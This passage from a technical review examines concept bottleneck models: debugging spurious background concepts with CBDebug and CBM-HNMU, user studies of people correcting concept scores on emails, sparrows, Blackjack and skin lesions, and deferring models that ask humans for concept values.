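With perfect labels, land backgrounds would make up 74% of the total weight in both classes, so the background would not help predict the type of bird. With the actual weights, land backgrounds make up about 39% of the weight for waterbirds and 88% for landbirds. These shares are much closer to each other than the original 5% and 95%, but a model can still gain from using the background.

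The third step is needed because large weights on a few photographs make training unstable. The lower a photograph's weight, the more likely CBDebug is to alter it. For the post-hoc model, it blends three parts of the photograph with one part of a generated picture of a marked concept, so a faint bamboo forest might appear in a photograph of a waterbird at sea. But CBDebug picks the concept at random, so it can also add bamboo to a photograph of a landbird already in a forest, which doesn't help break the link between bird and background.

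### Results on Waterbirds and MetaShift

Six computer science students marked concepts for two kinds of model. The post-hoc model's concepts are defined by text. PIP-Net's concepts have no names, so a person interprets each one from the ten training patches that activate it most. Retraining changed only the final linear layer of the post-hoc model, but all of PIP-Net. The MetaShift task here was to tell cats from dogs, with indoor and outdoor scenes as the misleading backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

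| Method | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Removal alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Reweighting without blending | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
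| Blending without reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

CBDebug doubled the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 25.8% to 51.9%, but that is still only about as good as random guessing. PIP-Net's result of 79.4% is more useful. Two methods that look for misleading patterns without human help brought PIP-Net to 71.7% and 75.4%, so the students' marks did help. Methods without a concept bottleneck can do better. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90%, even with no exceptions in the training data.

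Results for the post-hoc model vary too much between runs to rank CBDebug against reweighting alone, though reweighting alone scored almost 4 points higher on Waterbirds. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the variation to the random starting point and to chance in training. Differences between the students may also contribute, since pairs who marked the same post-hoc model on Waterbirds agreed on only 51% of concepts on average, compared with 98% for PIP-Net.

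In a separate experiment, the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the concepts instead. One task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Average accuracy probably fell because a person's sex helps to predict hair colour in most of these photographs, so a model that stops using it gets some of them wrong. Reweighting alone did better than CBDebug on both measures, with 53.3% in the worst group and 73.9% on average.

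CBDebug's final concepts are only partly reassuring. For dark hair, it replaced "male face" with "dark color", but "granite", "mirror" and "house" were also among the five most important concepts. For waterbirds, the top five included "orange wings" and "orange nape", which few gulls or albatrosses have. These names describe a bird rather than a background, but the scores may not depend on the bird.

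CBDebug also treats a marked concept as spurious for every class. This works for "beach" in Waterbirds, but not for a concept like "dog", which would be misleading for tables but essential for a class such as "kennel".

### Finding harmful concepts without a person

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of concepts and the repair, and applies the result to an ordinary network. Its method, CBM-HNMU, first finds classes that the network often confuses, such as similar flowers. It then uses concepts written by a language model to train a small concept model that imitates the network's predictions for those classes.

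The method adds up how much each concept lowered the score of the true class and raised the score of a wrong class that the concept model predicted. It then sets the weights of the most harmful concepts to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on the rest. The finished network keeps the effect of the edit, but it has no concept bottleneck, so a person can no longer correct its concepts.

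The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where one network improved from 80.9% to 83.6%. The average gain was about 1 point. When Xiong and colleagues removed randomly chosen concepts instead, they still got about 40% of the gain, averaged across two networks and three datasets. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the rest of the procedure, which includes extra training on the validation images.

One CBM-HNMU example also raises doubts about the concept names. The network had confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas, and the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, and neither flower has one. The concept's score may have responded to something real in the centre of the flower, but a person who trusted the name would misunderstand what the edit changed.

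These gains are in ordinary accuracy, so they can't be compared with CBDebug's gains in worst-group accuracy. A concept such as "beach" usually helps when the test photographs have the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so removing it could lower ordinary accuracy while making the model more reliable on photographs with different backgrounds.

Newer methods test automatic removal on Waterbirds. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) finds spurious concepts without background labels and suppresses them in an already trained network, which substantially improved worst-group accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removes background concepts across the layers of CLIP's image network, rather than only from its final output. This raised accuracy on waterbirds over land by 23%, compared with 5% for a sparse autoencoder, another way of splitting a network's internal values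 into concepts. Editing earlier layers may help by removing background information before it affects the scores of other concepts.

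## What happens when people do the correcting

The students who marked concepts for CBDebug judged each concept once for the whole model. Correcting concept scores takes more effort, because someone has to check every new image. Most experiments have only simulated these corrections. Real people may overlook a wrong concept, change a right one, or leave all the concepts alone.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people, who made 6,959 classifications in two studies. Participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent in one study, and whether CUB photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow in the other.

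### Emails and sparrows

The email task was familiar, but its six concepts were vague. Three suggested fraud (a problem alert, time pressure, and encouragement to open an attachment), and three suggested a legitimate email (an update notification, an operational tone, and a request for a reply). When two of the researchers labelled the emails independently, they agreed on only 74% of the concept labels.

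Few participants would have recognised the sparrows, but the concepts were easier to check, and the two researchers agreed on 90% of them. A yellow or orange eyebrow, a chest in the same colours and plain sides indicated Le Conte's sparrow. A crest, a white throat and a striped chest indicated the Savannah sparrow. The study used only photographs that clearly showed all these parts.

Each participant classified 10 items, and the model got eight of them right. One group had no support, and another saw only the model's predicted class. A third group also saw which of the six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change them. Nobody found out during the task whether their answers were right.

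The model's concept scores ran from −1 to 1, but participants saw them as on-or-off boxes. Clicking a box changed the score to the opposite extreme, so −0.5 became 1, and a second click restored −0.5. Participants therefore couldn't strengthen a score that was right but weak, such as 0.1 for a plainly visible white throat.

Two of the sparrow boxes had names that didn't match what their detectors had learned. Bogani and colleagues trained one detector on the CUB label "brown crown" but called it "crested head", defining a crest as a small tuft of feathers. They also renamed a detector for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck, as one for the eyebrow. Corrections could still work because the class predictor needed only the right pattern of values. The two species have opposite labels for all six concepts, so setting every box correctly amounts to telling the model the species. Success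 in this study therefore can't show that the "crested head" score detects crests.

### Accuracy with each kind of support

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy, with no significant differences between them. On sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group that saw only the predicted class did not. Anyone who copied the model's answers would have scored 80%, so people who could correct the model did only slightly better than the model alone.

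Part of the benefit of seeing concepts may have come from the instructions. Only the two groups that saw concepts received descriptions of the six features and the class that each one indicates. These descriptions would help someone who has never heard of a Savannah sparrow, even if the model's concept scores were random. A group that received the descriptions without the scores would have separated the two effects.

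Seeing the model's concepts didn't reliably protect people from its mistakes. It seemed to help with misclassified emails, where people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class. On misclassified sparrows, the reported averages imply that people who couldn't change the concepts were right about 50% of the time, compared with about 69% for unaided people, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who could correct the concepts were right 60% of the time.

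### Which concepts people changed

Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on sparrows. They still left most wrong concepts unchanged, partly because about a third of those who could make changes never did (31 of 87 people in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). The others changed about a third of the wrong email concepts and about half of the wrong sparrow concepts.

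On sparrows, accuracy was 88% when participants changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, it was 82% with a change and 83% without.

The email result is less surprising given how many of the concepts were already right. On the model's full set of test emails, only about 10% of the concept scores were wrong. At that rate, people who change 22% of wrong concepts and 9% of right ones change about four right concepts for every wrong one. The error rate was probably higher in the study, which included extra emails that the model had misclassified. But even if 20% of the concepts were wrong, people would still have changed more right concepts than wrong ones.

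Some of these apparent mistakes may have been reasonable, because language models produced the email concept labels and people can disagree about what counts as an "operational tone". Even perfect corrections would have left some emails misclassified. When given the labelled value of every concept, the class predictor got 93% of the test emails right, compared with 100% of the test sparrows.

### Did the corrections cause the improvement?

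The fairest test of correction compares people who could change the concepts with people who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them. On sparrows, those who could make changes were 83% accurate and those who couldn't were 82% accurate. On emails, both groups were 83% accurate. Neither study found a significant benefit from being able to make changes.

The sparrow study was the only one in which people who could correct concepts were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the predicted class, and this was true only after Bogani and colleagues excluded everyone who never made a change. The exclusion raised the first group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, compared with 79% for the second (p = 0.049). The comparison is uneven because the excluded participants, whose accuracy was about 77%, may have been less careful in general. The second group presumably included such people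 too, but nobody could identify and remove them.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the exclusion also strengthened the email result in their statistical model. With support, the odds of a right answer went from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds without it on emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times on sparrows. Carefulness may also matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

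Comparing different answers by the same people gives stronger evidence. Among participants in the sparrow study who made at least one change, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times higher on photographs where they made a change than on those where they didn't. A general difference between careful and careless people can't explain this, and the analysis also allows for some photographs being harder than others.

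It still doesn't prove that the changes caused the right answers. Participants had instructions to adjust the concepts to match their own view even if they agreed with the predicted class, so someone might have recognised a Savannah sparrow first and then switched on "striped chest". Recording each person's answer before and after the correction would show how often it changed their mind.

### Trust in the model

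Being able to change the concepts had no significant effect on overall trust, which Bogani and colleagues measured with eight questions. After they excluded people who never made a change, there was a small difference in both studies on one question, about whether the system performs the task better than a novice. In the email study, the median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 among people who changed concepts and 4 among those who saw only the predicted class. In the sparrow study, the medians were 4 and 5, respectively.

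Checking the concepts may have made people more aware of the model's errors. But their lower ratings were not better calibrated, because the model was 80% accurate, compared with 76% and 73% for unaided novices. The drop in ratings also depends on the same uneven exclusion as the accuracy result.

An exploratory analysis of the sparrow study looked at people's answers instead of their ratings, for photographs where the model had predicted the right species. Among people who could not change the concepts, each additional wrong concept lowered the odds of a right answer by an estimated 28%. There was no such drop among people who could change them. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was significant by itself. This is weak evidence that visible concept errors make people reject correct predictions and that being able to fix the errors helps.

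### Blackjack and skin photographs

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier run two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In the larger one, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. A move counted as right if it matched a published strategy guide.

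The players used either a model that was 98.9% accurate or one that was 81.3% accurate because it had learned from cards with a different design for aces and sevens. Of the 52 people who could change concepts, 23 did. The table gives players' accuracy in the groups without saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model.

| What players saw or did | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
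|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Also saw fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players who changed concepts were more accurate only with the less accurate model, which had more errors to fix. Of the 55 changes that players in this table made to the accurate model's concepts, 44 were partial or repeated adjustments, so these players were probably exploring how the model reacted. Across the whole study, players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Each of the eight groups had only 13 players, and the last two rows split those groups further by what players chose to do.

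In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology each looked at 10 skin photographs. They had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. All could change the model's concepts, and seven did. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's prediction. Those who made changes were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

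Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often doctors agreed with the model. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs overall. Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust, but the model may have been more than 70% accurate on the photographs where doctors left the concepts alone, because they probably changed concepts when it seemed wrong.

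In the Blackjack study, agreement with the model rose from 76.7% before players changed concepts to 83.3% afterwards. Furby and colleagues warn that this could also lead to over-trust. However, agreement can rise without any increase in trust, because a player can keep adjusting the concepts until the model suggests the move the player already prefers.

The controls in this study may also have confused people. Players used sliders between 0 and 1 even for yes-or-no facts about the cards. Bogani and colleagues point out that the values in between are hard to interpret, so they used on-off boxes instead.

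### Models that ask for help

In all these studies, people had to notice for themselves that a concept needed correcting. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider it unrealistic to expect people to do this and always enter the right value. Their model learns when to predict whether a yes-or-no concept is present and when to leave that decision to a person, who can make mistakes. It can also leave the choice of class to the person. By contrast, most of the earlier rules for choosing concepts assume that the person's answer will be right.

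The ideal loss for one concept is

loss = 1{model answers and is wrong} + 1{model asks} · (a + 1{person is wrong})

where a is the cost of asking. The model should therefore ask when its own chance of error is greater than the person's chance of error plus a. Take the robots' knees, which the detector got wrong half the time, and let a be 0.1. Asking the simulated expert, who was wrong 20% of the time, has an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the model should ask. Asking the language model, which was wrong about knees half the time, would raise the expected loss to 0.6.

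This loss counts whole errors, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Pugnana and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss that rewards the model for giving the right answer and for asking the person on training examples where the person was right. The training data must therefore include the person's answers as well as the true values. They prove that the best solution under the smooth loss is also best under the original one, provided that the concept detectors and the class predictor are trained separately and share no parameters.

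On artificial data with a person who was always right, a standard model reached about 83% accuracy. With the penalty for asking set to 0.15, the new model reached 95%, but the person had to supply 64% of the concepts and 17% of the classes. When the person supplied every concept and no classes, accuracy was only about 91%, so some of the improvement came from the person giving the final answer rather than from better concepts.

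Asking about both concepts and classes was most useful on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with class labels from people. The concepts were incomplete and couldn't separate deer from cats. When asking carried no penalty, the model reached 98.4% accuracy, and people decided the class for 18% of the images. It reached 90.7% when it could ask only about concepts and 91.9% when it could ask only about classes. The people's class labels contained mistakes, but the experiment assumed that their answers about concepts were always right.

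In the CUB experiment, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible answers about concepts from how certain the original crowdworkers had been, but assumed that the person always knew the species. Once the penalty for asking exceeded 0.05, the option to ask about concepts made no clear difference to accuracy. The remaining benefit came from asking for the species, which requires an expert who could have identified the bird without the model.

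In one successful example, a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow partly hidden by grass, the method selected only five of the 112 concepts to query, including ones about the bill and the barely visible back. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together the answers corrected the predicted species.

The method treats concepts as independent and applies the same penalty for asking a person about a concept as for asking about the class, although most people find it easier to judge a wing colour than to name a species. *DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related system that chooses between the model alone, the person alone, and both together.

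A direct question might also get answers from the third of participants in the email and sparrow studies who never clicked a box. Pugnana and colleagues took all their answers from existing labels or simulations, so their experiments didn't test whether people would answer such questions, or how carefully.
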